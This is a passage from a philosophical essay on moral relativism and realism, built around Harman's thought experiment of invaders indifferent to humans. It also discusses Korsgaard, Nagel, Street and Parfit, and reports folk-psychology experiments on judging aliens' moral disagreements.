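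This explains the oddity without relativism. In *Relativism and Rights* (1980), Lomasky says he wanted only to remove the reasons for accepting relativism, and did not claim to refute it. Harman could still retreat to the claim that "the invaders ought not to harm us" makes sense but is false, because the invaders have no reason not to harm us. He would then be relying on his theory of reasons, and the odd sound of the sentence would no longer support his argument.

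### The Martians in the classroom

In *Relativism, Truth, and Testing*, Harman describes trying a similar story on his students. Martians land on Earth, and none of our weapons can hurt them. They do not care about humans at all and have no reason to refrain from harming us. Might it still be true that they morally ought to refrain?

Harman describes three ways that students answer. One student says straight away that it would not be wrong of the Martians to harm people. Another says that it would be wrong and that the Martians have a moral reason to refrain. When Harman points out that the Martians in the story have no reason of any kind to refrain, this student drops the claim that they have a moral reason, and then the claim that harming people would be wrong. A third student starts the same way as the second but stands firm, saying, "I thought you meant no reason of self-interest." This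 student does not see how the Martians could lack a moral reason.

Harman takes the immediate "no" as strong evidence that a student is a relativist, and standing firm as strong evidence that a student is not. He is inclined to think that only a relativist could be talked out of the original answer. But students may change their answer simply because the teacher makes the rules of the story. A student who says "no" at once may think of the Martians as something like sharks, to which morality does not apply. The test also does not allow for a student who thinks that the Martians have no reason to refrain but would still be acting wrongly. Harman says openly that the test assumes a connection between morality and reasons, but such a student would reject that connection. He also gives no numbers, unlike the psychologists who have since asked people about moral disagreements with imaginary aliens.

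The student who stands firm is an externalist about reasons. On this view, human suffering gives the Martians a reason to hold back even if they could never care about it, so step 2 is false. Harman discusses a more careful version of this reply in *What Is Moral Relativism?* (1978). William Frankena distinguished *motivating* reasons, which could move the agent, from *justifying* reasons, which are reasons to think that the agent ought to do something. This distinction threatens the argument because, although the Martians may have no motivating reason to spare us, an externalist will deny that "ought" implies one. Perhaps "ought" does imply a justifying reason, but the Martians' indifference doesn't show that they lack one.

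Harman replies that Frankena has offered no evidence that the word "reason" is ambiguous in this way. He also argues that the definition is circular. To think that one ought to do something is to think that one has reasons to do it, so a justifying reason is a reason to think that one has reasons. This is a fair criticism of Frankena's wording, but an externalist can avoid it by saying that a reason is whatever counts in favour of an act, and that the pain an attack would cause counts against attacking. The story of the Martians cannot settle this dispute. The storyteller can describe how little they care, but can make them lack all *reason* to spare us only by stipulating it, and an externalist need not accept the stipulation.

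Harman argues for internalism on the grounds that it explains how moral demands differ from legal ones. A law applies to everyone in a territory, even people who have no good reason to obey it. He thinks a moral demand applies only to those who accept it, or who would accept it if they were not ignorant of the facts, confused or irrational. So the demand might still apply to invaders who attacked because they did not realise that humans feel pain. His argument for relativism works only if the invaders know exactly what they are doing and reason perfectly well. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that such coherent but monstrous agents are possible, while Kantians deny that any fully rational agent could be so indifferent.

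Judith Jarvis Thomson, who debated relativism with Harman in their 1996 book, also rejects his account of morality. According to a summary in the blog post *Fragments III* (2023), she argues that right and wrong are not simply a matter of what it is rational for an agent to want. If so, the invaders' attack could be wrong even if it served everything they wanted.

### From the invaders to relativism

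Even if the five steps are sound, relativism does not follow, because non-relativists can agree that some beings are subject to no moral demands. Harman himself gives infants as an example. Someone who believes in a single true morality could place the invaders in the same category. To reach relativism, Harman needs invaders who have their own morality, which binds them but does not forbid them to attack us.

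His theory explains how such invaders could exist. He thinks morality arises when the members of a group reach an implicit agreement, in which each intends to follow certain principles provided the others do. "Wrong" then works much like "large". A dog can be large compared with chihuahuas but not compared with dogs in general, and an act can be wrong in relation to one agreement but not another. Invaders could honour an agreement among themselves that gave humans no protection.

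In 1978 Harman distinguished three kinds of relativism:

- **Normative moral relativism** holds that two agents can be subject to different moral demands even though no deeper moral demand explains the difference. English and French drivers are not an example, because both are subject to the same demand to drive on the side that law and custom require.
- **Moral judgement relativism** holds that moral judgements contain a hidden reference to a person, a group or a set of demands. "The attack is wrong" is then incomplete, just as "George is tall" is incomplete until we know whether he is tall for a man or for a basketball player.
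- **Meta-ethical relativism** holds that two judgements about the same case can really conflict and both be right.

The story of the invaders bears most directly on normative moral relativism, because it is about which demands apply to them. Someone can accept this view without accepting the others. An existentialist might think that people are bound only by principles they accept, and still hold that when two observers disagree about whether someone acted wrongly, at most one of them is right.

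One objection to normative relativism is that "follow the principles you accept" is itself a universal moral demand, so the view contradicts itself. Harman answers that a demand of rationality, rather than of morality, may explain the difference between agents. Paul Boghossian, however, argues in *Relativism about Morality* that one version of relativism is coherent but implausible and another makes no sense, so there must be at least some objective moral truths.

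Harman's main evidence for the agreement theory is that most people think it worse to harm someone than to fail to help. For example, they think a doctor must not cut up one patient to save five others who need organs. Harman explains this view as the result of bargaining. Everyone gains from a rule against harm, but the rich and strong would lose from a strong duty to help, so people settle on a strict rule against harm and a weaker duty to help.

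Lomasky cites Christopher New's objection that a person who is strong but poor has little to gain from a mutual promise of non-violence with someone who is weak but rich. A bargain between civilisations based on self-interest therefore does not protect the defenceless, and neither does Parfit's argument for restraint.

Harman recognises that power matters. Slaves, unlike animals, can threaten to rebel, which can make it rational for their owners to accept a wider agreement. He also thinks that the wish for coherence puts constant pressure on people to give up arbitrary distinctions, such as that between people born slave and people born free. But habit and self-interest can outweigh this pressure. Humans could not threaten invulnerable Martians, so they would have to hope that the Martians cared a great deal about coherence.

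Lomasky also doubts that a morality based on bargaining would last once people understood it, because they might respect their duties less if they learned that these were simply the best terms the weak could get. Harman objects that this assumes relativism is false. Lomasky agrees, but points out that Harman was supposed to show that relativism best explains our moral convictions, so he can't ignore the convictions it doesn't fit.

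Harman and Lomasky also disagree about natural rights, which people have simply because they are people. In *Moral Relativism as a Foundation for Natural Rights* (1980), Harman argues that relativism is the only plausible foundation for these rights. Lomasky replies that relativism is incompatible with natural rights, because a right created by an agreement binds only the parties to it. To protect the victims of an invasion, a right must also bind invaders who never joined the agreement.

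### Who can truly say what?

As in the earlier case, A attacks B, and A's code permits conquest while B's forbids it. This time a third civilisation, C, is watching, and its code also forbids conquest. The table shows how three relativist views assess what people might say.

| Statement | Agent relativism | Appraiser relativism | Harman's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| A victim from B: "The invaders are acting wrongly" | False | True | A misuse of language |
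| An invader from A: "We are not acting wrongly" | True | True | True, if said to other invaders |
| A bystander from C: "The invaders are acting wrongly" | False | True | A misuse of language |

Under agent relativism, the victims and the invaders can really disagree, but the invaders are always right. The bystander's opposition to conquest makes no difference, because only the invaders' code counts. Few victims would accept this, although they could still say that the destruction of their civilisation was terrible.

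Appraiser relativism allows the victims' judgement to be true, but it also seems to allow contradictions. In a handout on the philosopher David Lyons, MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) gives the example of Alice, who judges that Claudia's abortion was wrong, and Barbara, who judges that it was not. If both judgements are valid, the same act seems to be both wrong and not wrong. An appraiser relativist can reply that each judgement refers to the speaker's own code. The victim then means that the attack violates B's code, and the invader means that it does not violate A's. These statements are compatible, so it is hard to explain what the two sides disagree about. The philosopher Charles Stevenson thought that people in such a dispute at least disagree in attitude, since one side wants the attack to stop and the other wants it to continue.

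Harman tries to avoid both problems by restricting what people may say. An inner judgement requires the speaker, the audience and the agent to share the relevant moral attitudes. Two relativists who find they are relying on different moralities should stop calling the act simply "wrong" or "not wrong". This leads to an odd asymmetry between humans and invaders. Harman accepts that if an act would be wrong for someone else, it would be wrong for him in a similar situation, but he rejects the converse. It would therefore be wrong of humans who accept a ban on conquest to do to another planet what the invaders do to Earth, even though it is not wrong of the invaders.

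Harman allows that people who are not relativists can really contradict each other and both be right, in the sense that each judgement is correct in relation to the speaker's own morality. He compares this to motion, since a man sitting still on Earth is moving in relation to someone on Saturn. Stich raises a difficulty in *What Is Harman-Style Relativism?* On a simple theory of truth, saying that "conquest is wrong" is true just means that conquest is wrong. Anyone whose moral framework includes that claim must then call it true, and cannot also say that no framework is true. Harman replies that this simple rule does not work for statements that depend on the speaker's position, such as Jack's statement "I am sick", which is not true just because Harman is sick.

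That reply removes the contradiction, but the comparison with motion has another weakness. Two observers who describe the same movement differently state the same facts in different ways. In MIT OpenCourseWare notes on Harman's argument, a lecturer objects that this is not true of Hitler and Martin Luther King. It does not seem true of A and B either, since each could know every fact about how the other's code applies and still oppose the other's actions.

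In his 1996 book with Thomson, Harman compares moral disagreement to a disagreement about what to pay for a house, which has no correct answer in advance except in relation to a framework. Thomson thinks some moral disagreements are more like a dispute about whether the house has a ghost, in which one side is right. Harman's comparison is a poor model for an invasion, because invaders whom nobody can resist do not have to reach an agreement.

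Thomson defends the view that we can find out that some moral claims are true. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Knowing right from wrong* (2005) sets out the opposing sceptical argument that we can never know this, because facts never logically entail a moral conclusion and we have no other way to reach one. But similar reasoning would show that we cannot know about the future from the past, or about other people's minds from their behaviour, so something must be wrong with it. Perhaps facts can support a conclusion without entailing it. The pain that an invasion causes would then give us good reason to think the invasion wrong, although Harman separately doubts that moral facts explain anything we observe. This reply works better against the sceptic than against the relativist, who can agree that we know conquest is wrong but add that we know it only in relation to our own code.

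### The complaint that relativism resolves nothing

Even a consistent relativism may seem useless to people under attack. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, makes this complaint about a possible conflict between humans and a superintelligent AI, one that outperforms every human at a wide range of tasks, including moral reasoning. Such a system might reach moral conclusions that most humans could not understand. Relativists could treat it as belonging to a foreign moral culture, but Lu argues that they could "merely record the clash", with no criterion for deciding between the two sides, even if human survival depended on it.

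Lu also argues that relativism depends on imagination. Relativists excuse people from other cultures because they think that, had they grown up there themselves, they would probably have made the same judgements. But no human can imagine growing up as a superintelligence. This may be a good objection to some forms of relativism, but Harman's argument doesn't depend on imagining ourselves in the invaders' place. He asks what the invaders have reason to do, and the answer would be the same even if nobody could imagine being one of them.

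The lack of a criterion is a more serious problem. A relativist can reply that relative facts still provide definite answers. Kagan's *Answering Moral Skepticism* compares them to facts about diet. Someone short of calcium should eat plenty of dairy and someone lactose intolerant should avoid it, and either can be mistaken about what to eat. Similarly, there may be a correct answer to what humans ought to do when attacked. But both people can follow their own diets, whereas humans and invaders cannot both have the Earth.

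Relativists can also say that no theory of moral truth will stop an invasion, since the Martians will attack even if a realist tells them they are wrong. Under Harman's theory, humans still have guidance, because their agreement can include rules for dealing with enemies. They can fight, accept limits on how they fight, and offer terms if the other side has anything to gain.

A bystander still needs to know which side to help. Bernard Williams argued that relativism always comes too early or too late to be useful here. Before two societies know about each other, neither has another society's code to take a relativist view of. Once they can affect each other, the members of each must use their own moral ideas to decide whether the strangers count as part of "us". If C believes that all peoples have an equal claim to live, it can go to B's aid without first settling whether its code is privileged.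 C may find this unsatisfying, though, if it wants to tell A that it is defending more than its own code.

Lu does not think realism does much better. If there are objective moral facts, a superintelligent AI is more likely than humans to discover them, so its disagreement with us might be evidence that we are wrong. People who deferred to it could put humanity at risk, and realism would give little help to those who refused. The collaborators in Williams's story had the same problem with their wise visitors. Harman's invaders pose less of a problem for a realist, because they attack out of indifference to human suffering, which is no evidence that the suffering does not matter.

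## The argument for realism: must objective value be neutral?

If moral realism is true, it may be wrong for Harman's invaders to wipe us out even though they have no interest in sparing us. But realism does not by itself imply that the end of a civilisation would be bad from every position, because realists disagree about which moral claims are true, and some accept claims that favour one's own group.

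### Objective reasons to favour one's own

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Street lists several widespread human judgements, including that we have greater obligations to our own children than to strangers. A realist can think that this is true even for a parent who feels nothing for her children. A realist can say the same of each civilisation's preference for its own survival. Sen's positional objectivity allows for facts of this kind.

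Parfit, who defended realism in his later work, thought that we have impartial reasons but also reasons to be more concerned about our own well-being. In *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016) discuss his example of a shipwreck in which you can save either yourself or a stranger who would live longer. Parfit argues that even people who think it would be wrong to save yourself should admit that you have sufficient reason to do it. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that the stranger has more years to lose, so her reason to hope for rescue is stronger than yours, impartially considered. All three are realists, but they disagree about whether your reasons depend on who you are.

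A philosopher who argues from realism to neutral value has to show that objective truths about value cannot be agent-relative, or at least that we have no good grounds for believing any that are.

### Sidgwick and the point of view of the universe

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that one individual's good is no more important, "from the point of view of the universe", than anyone else's. Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, quotes the principle Sidgwick based on this. Each of us must regard another person's good as much as our own, except where it is smaller, or where we are less certain of knowing or achieving it. The exceptions let A spend most of its effort on its own people, since A knows best what they need, but A still may not count a loss as less bad merely because it falls on B.

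In *The Methods of Ethics* (1907), Sidgwick also thought it arbitrary to exclude any being capable of pleasure and pain, so his principle would cover aliens as well as animals. The principle gives every agent the same ranking of outcomes and does not depend on the cosmic standpoint that Bernard Williams rejected.

Sidgwick thought that this principle was self-evident, but he found egoism just as rational. An egoist can admit that her happiness matters no more than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe and still ask why she should adopt that point of view when deciding what to do. Sidgwick called this conflict the *dualism of practical reason* and despaired of finding a rational basis for choosing between the two principles. So although he gave neutral value its best-known slogan, he did not think that objectivity was enough to establish it. The people of A could likewise accept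 that their civilisation has no special importance in the universe and see no reason to stop putting it first.

### Nagel on pain

Nagel starts from a particular bad thing instead of a general principle. His examples of the headache and the burn patient suggest that pain is bad, and not merely bad for the person who has it. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he argues that an observer can reach this conclusion without leaving anything out, because a sufferer's most basic sense that her pain is bad does not involve the thought of herself. An observer who thinks "This experience ought not to go on, whoever is having it" is therefore adopting the sufferer's own evaluation.

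Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objects that everyone's pain can be equally awful without being agent-neutrally awful. A thousand people's pains could be equally awful and each give a reason only to the person who has it. Nagel's remark about the sufferer's thoughts doesn't fully answer this. Someone who jumps out of the way of a falling rock may think only "danger!", but the rock is still a danger only to him. People can leave themselves out of a thought because it so obviously concerns them.

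Nagel does not think that everything people want has neutral value. Korsgaard explains in *The Reasons We Can Share* (1993) that he limits people's authority to make something valuable for everyone by wanting it. In his view, they have this authority over what their own lives are like, so everyone has reason to care about their pleasure and pain, their basic needs, their freedom and self-respect, and their access to opportunities and resources. This authority does not extend to things wholly outside themselves, so if someone wants a statue of himself to stand on a university campus after his death, his wish gives nobody else a reason to put one up.

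An invasion would deprive A's people of almost everything on Nagel's neutral list. But their wish for A to continue long after their own deaths is uncomfortably similar to the wish for a statue. If A were going to die out painlessly, outsiders would have reason to spare its people distress about it, but the wish itself would give outsiders no reason to keep A going. Anyone who thinks outsiders do have such a reason needs another basis for it, such as Frick's idea that humanity is valuable for its own sake.

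### Korsgaard and the right to complain

Korsgaard, an American Kantian, thinks Nagel's choice between relative and neutral value is incomplete. Something could be a reason for everyone because its value exists independently of anyone's interest in it, or because it begins as one person's reason and becomes a reason for others through their relationship to that person. Korsgaard defends the second view. She holds that reasons are claims people make on one another, not properties of outcomes, and that morality is about how we should relate to each other rather than what we should bring about.

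She argues for this by considering whether victims can complain. Nagel classes the reason not to maltreat others as agent-relative, because it depends on the agent's special relation to his own actions. He also thinks that someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro has an agent-relative reason to do so. If the climber stays at home, other people may think him irrational, but his choice is none of their business. Korsgaard points out that if B's reason not to attack A belonged only to B in the same way, the attack would be none of A's business. A could observe that B was ignoring a reason B had, but could not complain. Since A plainly can complain, A and B must share the reason.

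Korsgaard holds that it is wrong to use people in ways to which they could not possibly consent. She discusses Bernard Williams's story of a captain who is about to have twenty captives shot, but will release nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. She thinks Jim should find out what the captives want. If the oldest steps forward and asks Jim to shoot him, Jim can do it without treating him as a mere means. If the captives are pacifists who would rather die than ask an innocent man to kill, Jim has more reason to refuse. Jim faces the same choice between one death and twenty in both versions, but the captives' wishes change what he has reason to do. This helps explain why A's bequest of its land to B, to which the people of A agreed, differs from a conquest that gives both civilisations the same welfare.

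Korsgaard also answers a conqueror who claims to serve a higher purpose. She thinks that ambition normally combines the belief that something would be good with the wish to be the one who does it. A scholar may think that someone should write an excellent book on Kant and want to write it herself, but this gives her no reason to stop a rival from writing one. Likewise, B may want a great civilisation to flourish and want that civilisation to be B. If B destroys A to make sure that it is the one that flourishes, it shows what Korsgaard calls "a very familiar perversion" of ambition.

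Her view explains very well why A can object to an attack, but it gives little guidance on ranking outcomes. She denies that goods add up across people, since the sum of my happiness and yours is not good for anyone. This makes it hard for her to explain why it would be worse for an asteroid to destroy a thousand inhabited planets than to destroy one. Nor does she think it is better for more people to exist, so it is unclear what would be bad about the result if everyone freely stopped having children.

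It is also uncertain whether her argument works against Harman's invaders. She adapts it from Nagel's early work, where a victim asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The attacker realises that he would resent it as well as dislike it, and resentment implies that the other person had a reason to stop. The argument would therefore apply to invaders who would resent being attacked themselves, but not to invaders who would only dislike it, as we dislike bad weather.

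### Enoch's coin toss

David Enoch, a realist, argues for objectivity from how we should deal with conflict. He gives the argument in *How Objectivity Matters*, and Manne and Sobel examine the version in his 2011 book in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*. Suppose two friends want to spend the afternoon together, but one would rather play tennis and the other see a film. It would be wrong for either to insist, so they should take turns choosing or toss a coin. But if they disagree about the way to a grandmother's house, and one of them is right and has better grounds for her belief, she may insist.

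Enoch thinks we should treat moral conflicts like the disagreement about the route. Suppose B wants to destroy A for its land, and A objects that this would be wrong. If A's objection were merely a preference, A and B would be like the friends, and A ought to accept an impartial solution such as a coin toss, which would give it an even chance of survival. Hardly anyone would say that A must agree to this. Enoch concludes that theories which reduce morality to people's attitudes have unacceptable moral implications. He regards this as an argument against those theories, not as a proof that there are moral truths.

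Manne and Sobel reply that many conflicts of preference do not call for compromise. If you have two watches and I want both, you do not owe me one. The friends should compromise because they both most want to spend the afternoon together. A and B have no such shared aim, since A just wants B to leave it alone. A can therefore refuse the coin toss even if only preferences are involved. And when people need to act together, compromise seems right in moral conflicts too. If two people can save a child only by agreeing on a method, and each thinks a different method is slightly better morally, they should toss a coin.

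A coin toss would also probably not be impartial. A has 8 units of welfare to lose and B has only 6 to gain, so someone who gave both sides' interests equal weight would choose peace.

If Enoch's argument succeeds, it supports objective value, but not necessarily neutral value. Suppose it is objectively true that each civilisation should put itself first, and A and B both know this. They then agree about all the moral facts, as Cullity's two parents might, so neither can stand its ground by saying that the other is mistaken. Their conflict seems to call for an impartial solution. But Enoch's principle applies only to *mere* preferences, and A could reply that it ought to prefer its own survival.

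### Bees, lions and moral knowledge

The evolutionary challenge to realism is about how we could know any moral truths, neutral or relative. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that if people were raised in exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried females would think it a "sacred duty" to kill their brothers, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

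The philosopher Michael Ruse applied similar reasoning to aliens in his essay "Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?" (1985). Ruse regards our moral sense as an adaptation that helped our ancestors cooperate, and does not think it has any deeper foundation. If he is right, whether intelligent aliens would share our horror of rape depends on how they reproduce and live together. They might well have rules about fairness, since cooperation is useful to many kinds of creature, but we would have no reason to expect those rules to protect us.

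Street turned this line of thought into a dilemma for realists. Her first premise is that natural selection has had an enormous influence on our values. People nearly everywhere believe that they have reason to survive, to help their families and to return favours. Creatures who believed the opposite would have left few descendants. She thinks that selection shaped basic tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's feeling that a favour calls for one in return. She does not claim that genes determine our considered opinions, only that these opinions would have been very different if our basic tendencies had been. If we had evolved more like lions, males might often feel that the situation called for killing another male's offspring, and the mothers might not hold it against them. Conquerors with that ancestry might see nothing wrong with killing the children of the people they defeated.

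Realists then have to say how these evolutionary influences relate to the moral truth. If the two are unrelated, it would be an extraordinary coincidence for our values to be mostly true. Street compares forming values this way to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. A realist may reply that we can correct our values by reflecting on them. Street answers that we can assess a value only by relying on our other values, and that evolution has influenced those too.

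Alternatively, a realist can say that there is a relation, because recognising moral truths helped our ancestors. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. A Venus flytrap survives because it closes when an insect lands on it. Similarly, feeling that their children need protection leads parents to protect them. That is enough to explain why the feeling spread, whether or not it is objectively true that parents should protect their children.

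Street describes her evolutionary claims as speculative, and she does not conclude that nothing matters. As Kahane (2014) summarises her reasoning in *Evolution and Impartiality*, if realism were true, our evolutionary history would mean that we have no moral knowledge, but we do have some, so realism is false. For Street, then, the conquest of A can be terrible, but its badness depends on the attitudes of those who value things.

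Skarsaune (2011) defends realism in *Darwin and moral realism*. According to Kahane, he argues that if pain really is bad, evolution has given us a true belief about it, even though it did not select that belief for its truth. If pain is not really bad, we are badly mistaken, but we would be mistaken wherever our belief came from. This argument may save realism, but it does not favour neutral value, because if parents really do have special duties to their children, evolution has given us a true belief about that as well.

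### Does impartiality escape?

De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, think that the evolutionary challenge defeats some moral beliefs but not others. Crisp (2025), in an article of the same title, writes that they build on Sidgwick's reply to Darwin. Sidgwick said that Darwin's example of the bees may cast doubt on particular common-sense rules, but does not undermine the abstract principle that everyone's good counts equally.

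According to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, evolution would have led us to care about ourselves, our relatives, people who cooperate with us, and members of our own small group, which was typically no larger than 200. It would not have led us to sacrifice our interests for strangers from whom we could expect nothing, so a belief in universal benevolence needs a different explanation. They suggest that reason evolved because it solved practical problems, and then let us discover truths that don't help us survive. They conclude that egoism and partiality lose their support but universal benevolence does not, which would resolve Sidgwick's dualism.

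If Singer and de Lazari-Radek are right, both A and B have reason to distrust their own loyalty. Evolution would probably have made each of them feel that its own survival mattered most, whether or not that was true. In 2016 Singer and de Lazari-Radek called their argument persuasive but not decisive.

One difficulty is that evolution does not obviously explain loyalty to a *civilisation*. A citizen of A who would die for billions of people she has never met also goes far beyond what we would expect natural selection to favour. Her loyalty may come from feelings that evolved in small groups and now extend to a much larger one. But universal benevolence could come from the same feelings, extended further still. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, likewise argues that universal benevolence is open to debunking.

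Kahane raises a more serious problem. Universal benevolence requires us to give equal weight to everyone's good, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone. We cannot apply it without some beliefs about this, such as that suffering is bad. Yet hardly any belief is easier to explain by evolution, since animals that enjoyed being injured would have been less likely to survive. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit partiality, it should also discredit the belief that suffering is bad. A neutral observer would then have to weigh A's and B's welfare equally without knowing what welfare is. Any defence of the belief about suffering, such as that it remains plausible on careful reflection, could be used to defend partiality too.

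Bramble tries to defend the belief about suffering by reversing the usual evolutionary story, in which animals came to hate pain because it warned them of injury. He suggests that animals may have hated pain from the start because it really is bad, and that evolution then favoured those that happened to feel pain when they were injured. Bramble admits that hatred of pain and its link with injury might instead have evolved together, which would support Kahane. He finds this less plausible because pain seems to deserve our hatred. But pain would also seem that way if evolution had made us hate it, so Kahane's objection still stands.

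In an article of December 2025, Crisp, a former opponent of de Lazari-Radek and Singer, gives them some support. He used to defend a version of Sidgwick's dualism, but now has doubts about the rationality of self-interest. He imagines visiting two planets, one where rational beings are willing to sacrifice value for no reason and another where they give no extra weight to their own good. He thinks the wasteful beings' rationality is more open to doubt. He also finds egoism less secure because it depends on there being a lasting self. A similar doubt applies to civilisations, whose members, language and customs may all change over a few thousand years.

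Crisp's comparison supports only the modest principle that, other things being equal, there is a reason to produce more well-being rather than less. He accepts that rights, desert or partiality might outweigh that reason. The principle also does not always favour the victims of a conquest, since some conquerors, like the more productive alien visitors, could raise total welfare. Therefore, even if value is objective and neutral, it does not follow that the destruction of a civilisation is always bad.

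### Aliens who have thought it through

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit hoped that people would come to similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He thought that if we would still disagree deeply under these conditions, we would have reason to doubt that any of us can recognise truths about what matters.

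Street does not expect everyone to agree. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses Allan Gibbard's "ideally coherent Caligula", who wants above all to make other people suffer and is fully informed and perfectly consistent. Street thinks that such a person is possible and need not be making any mistake. Since she believes that people's reasons depend on their own values, she accepts that he has reason to torture, while the rest of us have excellent reasons to stop him.

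Aliens might reflect as fully as anyone could and still destroy humanity. On Street's view, they may have done what they had most reason to do, while humans had most reason to resist them. No further fact makes one side right. *Subjectivism and moral authority* illustrates this view with a fight between two AI systems, one of which wants to fill the world with paperclips and the other with staples. Nothing beyond the systems' own goals favours either one. The essay describes a feeling that this view leaves out something central to moral life, though the feeling alone does not show that the view is false.

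If Parfit's hope is justified, the aliens' attack has several possible explanations. They may have missed something, such as what human pain is like, or their own evolved feelings may have distorted their judgement. But treating the attack itself as proof of distortion would be cheating, because no disagreement could then count against Parfit. The aliens might also agree with us that the attack was wrong and carry it out anyway. Or the aliens may be right, and humans would reach the same conclusion if they reflected as carefully. Finally, ideal reflection may lead everyone to a partial principle, on which each species should put its own survival first. Humans and aliens could then agree completely about morality and still fight to the death, unless they also agreed on a rule against conquest.

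Agreement between humans and aliens would be better evidence for realism than agreement among humans, who share an evolutionary history. If the descendants of lion-like and bee-like animals both believed in returning favours, this would be weak evidence, because cooperation could have been useful to both. It would be much stronger evidence if both had concluded, against their evolved inclinations, that strangers' lives matter as much as their own. Crisp doubts that even humans agree as much as de Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest. They cite support for universal benevolence from Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu thinkers, but he points out that those traditions mostly tie beneficence to roles and reciprocity, and often approve of some self-love.

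## Experiments and surveys on how people judge

Realists and relativists both appeal to what people ordinarily think about morality. Harman questioned his own students about Martians, and psychologists and philosophers have put similar cases to thousands of people. The early results suggested that most people are not relativists. In a 2004 study by the philosopher Shaun Nichols, participants considered a disagreement between John, who says it is okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and Fred, who says it isn't. About 78 per cent thought that one of them was right and the other wrong, and the rest said there was no fact of the matter. Psychologists call the majority's answer *objectivist*.

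In *Folk Moral Relativism*, Sarkissian, Park and colleagues (2011) suspected that such results depended on whom people imagined disagreeing. If two people disagree about whether January is a winter month, one must be wrong if both live in America, but both may be right if one lives in Australia. People who know this might still say that one must be wrong if nobody mentions the southern hemisphere.

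### Sam, the Mamilon and the Pentar

In their first experiment, 223 students at Baruch College in New York read about two acts. Horace kills his youngest child because he finds him extremely unattractive, and Dylan tests the sharpness of an expensive new knife by stabbing a passer-by at random. Two judges disagree about each act: a classmate of the participant thinks it is morally wrong, and someone else thinks it is permissible. For one group of students, the second judge was Sam, another student at their college. For another group, it was a Mamilon, a member of an isolated Amazonian tribe with a traditional warrior culture. For the rest, it was a Pentar, an extraterrestrial that has no interest in friendship or love and mainly wants to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. The students then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that at least one of the two judges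 must be wrong.

Average agreement was 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar. So when the judge was an alien, students leaned towards saying that both sides could be right about a father who kills his child for being ugly. Answers varied widely within each group (the standard deviations were all above 2 points), so an average near the middle of the scale may reflect two opposed camps rather than many undecided people.

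American students might simply have thought it rude to call foreigners mistaken, so Sarkissian and colleagues repeated the experiment with 151 students at the National University of Singapore. The trend was the same but much weaker. The identity of the second judge accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in answers, compared with 16 per cent at Baruch. In a third experiment, 61 students at the College of Charleston considered all three judges side by side. When people can compare their own answers, they often correct differences they regard as bias, but these students' averages still fell from 5.2 to 4.3 to 3.7.

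Another 118 Charleston students read versions in which the killer and the stabber were either American or Algerian. The nationality of the person who acted made no overall difference, but the identity of the judge still did.

The last two experiments, at Duke University, tested whether participants were relativists about everything. A Mamilon and a classmate disagreed either about moral matters, such as whether a man may rob the Red Cross to pay for a holiday, or about plain facts, such as whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse or flew in by helicopter. Among 88 students, average agreement that one of the two must be wrong was 5.5 for the facts and 3.3 for the moral cases. The second experiment, with another 90 students, separated truth from justification. These students tended to reject the claim that one of the moral beliefs must be *incorrect* (2.9), but were more willing to say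 that one of the judges must lack *good reason* for a moral belief (4.4). For the facts, they agreed more that one belief must be incorrect (4.7) than that one judge must lack good reason (3.0), perhaps because someone who has never heard of Napoleon could have good reason to believe a false story about him. The moral answers are harder to interpret. Perhaps students thought that the Mamilon's belief was true by Mamilon standards but badly supported, or perhaps they were reluctant to call another culture's belief "incorrect".

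### Does the alien know that stabbing hurts?

In *Folk Moral Objectivism*, Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021) offered a different explanation. Participants might suppose that the Mamilon thought the stabbing was part of a ritual, or that the Pentar did not realise the victim minded. The two judges would then be evaluating different acts, and both could be right even if morality is objective.

They first repeated the experiment with 615 American adults. Agreement fell as before, although the average for the Pentar was now slightly above the middle of the scale.

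| Who thinks the act is permissible | Baruch students (2011) | Charleston students (2011) | American adults (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fellow student | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| A Mamilon | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| A Pentar | 3.2 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

Sousa and colleagues then asked participants, on another seven-point scale, whether they had assumed that the second judge understood the victim's aversion to harm. Average agreement was 5.7 for the fellow student, 4.5 for the Mamilon and 3.4 for the Pentar. People who assumed less understanding were less likely to say that one judge must be wrong. But this did not account for the whole effect, because participants still gave more relativist answers for the Mamilon and the Pentar than for the fellow student after the researchers adjusted for these assumptions.

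Sousa and colleagues removed the ambiguity in their next experiment, with 244 people, by making the child healthy and having Dylan's counterpart stab "an innocent person on the street against their will". Participants chose one of three answers instead of rating a statement: only the judge who condemned the act was correct, both judges were correct, or there was no truth of the matter. When the other judge was American, 82 per cent said that only the condemning judge was correct. The share was 74 per cent for a Mamilon and 53 per cent for an alien that could not feel friendship, love, pleasure or pain.

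Nearly half of the participants still would not say that the alien was wrong. Sousa and colleagues therefore asked 238 people about an alien called Velvet and varied what Velvet could feel and understand. When Velvet felt no pain and did not understand that humans dislike being stabbed, 48 per cent said that only the human judge was correct. This rose to 70 per cent when Velvet felt no pain but did understand, and to 74 per cent when Velvet both understood and had feelings like ours.

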